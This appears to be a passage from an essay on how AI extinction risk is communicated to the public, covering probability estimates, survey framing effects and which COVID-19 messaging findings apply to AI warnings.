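When Hubinger posted that the chance of extinction within a decade was more than 10%, many people saw the post as either a blunder or an attempt to market Anthropic through fear, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). If he had said only that AI "could" kill everyone, readers couldn't have told whether he meant a chance of one in two or one in a million. The case for a costly slowdown depends on how likely extinction is, so a speaker who has an estimate should normally give it.

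A percentage can mislead because it sounds like a measurement and tends to lose its conditions as people repeat it. Hubinger's figure covers extinction within ten years, while Amodei's 25% includes catastrophes short of extinction. Anyone stating the odds honestly would therefore give the outcome and the period, and say that the number is a personal judgement.

Numbers can also have the opposite of the intended effect. Before reading any argument, respondents to the AI Impacts survey put the chance of extinction or a severe loss of power at 24% on average, with a median of 11%. The argument from expert opinion gave 5% as an example of what experts believe, and one reader suggested that this had lowered people's answers. People also gave substantially lower estimates when they chose from buttons, which included "less than 1%", than when they used a slider or typed a number, which suggests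 that few had a firm figure in mind.

Koçak and colleagues found that 76% of the conclusions about AI in the podcast interviews they analyzed depended on at least one step the speaker never stated. Stating those steps would help listeners judge an argument, but LeCun and Yampolskiy would still disagree about whether people could recover from an AI failure.

### Warnings without a remedy

Forlini argued in Fortune that Coxon's warning was more likely to create anxiety than change because it gave people nothing to act on. None of the AI studies tested this by comparing alarming messages that suggested an action with ones that did not. The late September polls show little sign of fatalism. Most Americans wanted companies to slow down or stop, and people who thought the outcome was already decided would have little reason to ask for that.

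A warning can be useful before anyone has a remedy, because the people who notice a danger often cannot fix it themselves. In January 2020 there was no vaccine or proven treatment for COVID-19, but because of the alarm, laboratories had reason to start developing tests and vaccines, and hospitals had reason to order equipment. This is a good reason to warn researchers and governments, but a weaker one for a television tour, because most viewers cannot look for a remedy and need to know what they can usefully ask for.

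### Which COVID-19 findings carry over

The finding that a short text has little effect carries over reasonably well from COVID-19 to AI. Dorison and colleagues' loss message made people more anxious but hardly changed their intentions, and Hoes and Gilardi's headlines moved beliefs by about a quarter of a point. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) also reports modest effects from German experiments on AI, which depended on the format.

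The evidence on candour carries over only partly to AI risk. In Petersen and colleagues' vaccine experiments, openness about drawbacks reduced acceptance but increased trust. The counterarguments in the AI Impacts survey likewise made the case for AI risk less persuasive, but nobody measured whether they increased trust in the people making that case. For people who expect to give warnings for years, the effect on trust matters more than the effect on persuasion.

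Other findings from COVID-19 are only assumed to apply to AI. Lammers and colleagues increased support for distancing by taking people through the arithmetic of doubling. Trippenbach and colleagues blame the same tendency to underestimate exponential growth for public indifference to scenarios such as *AI 2027*, but did not test whether correcting it would change anyone's mind about AI. In the surveys by Jørgensen and colleagues, people who felt able to take precautions were more likely to take them. It may be much harder to give people that sense of control over AI risk, because staying at home in 2020 reduced a person's own risk that day, while the effect of signing a petition about AI depends on millions of others and on a government.

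The strongest evidence that messages changed behaviour during the pandemic came from Fox News viewers, who heard Carlson or Hannity nightly for weeks. The AI experiments, by contrast, lasted one sitting and recorded what people said at the end.
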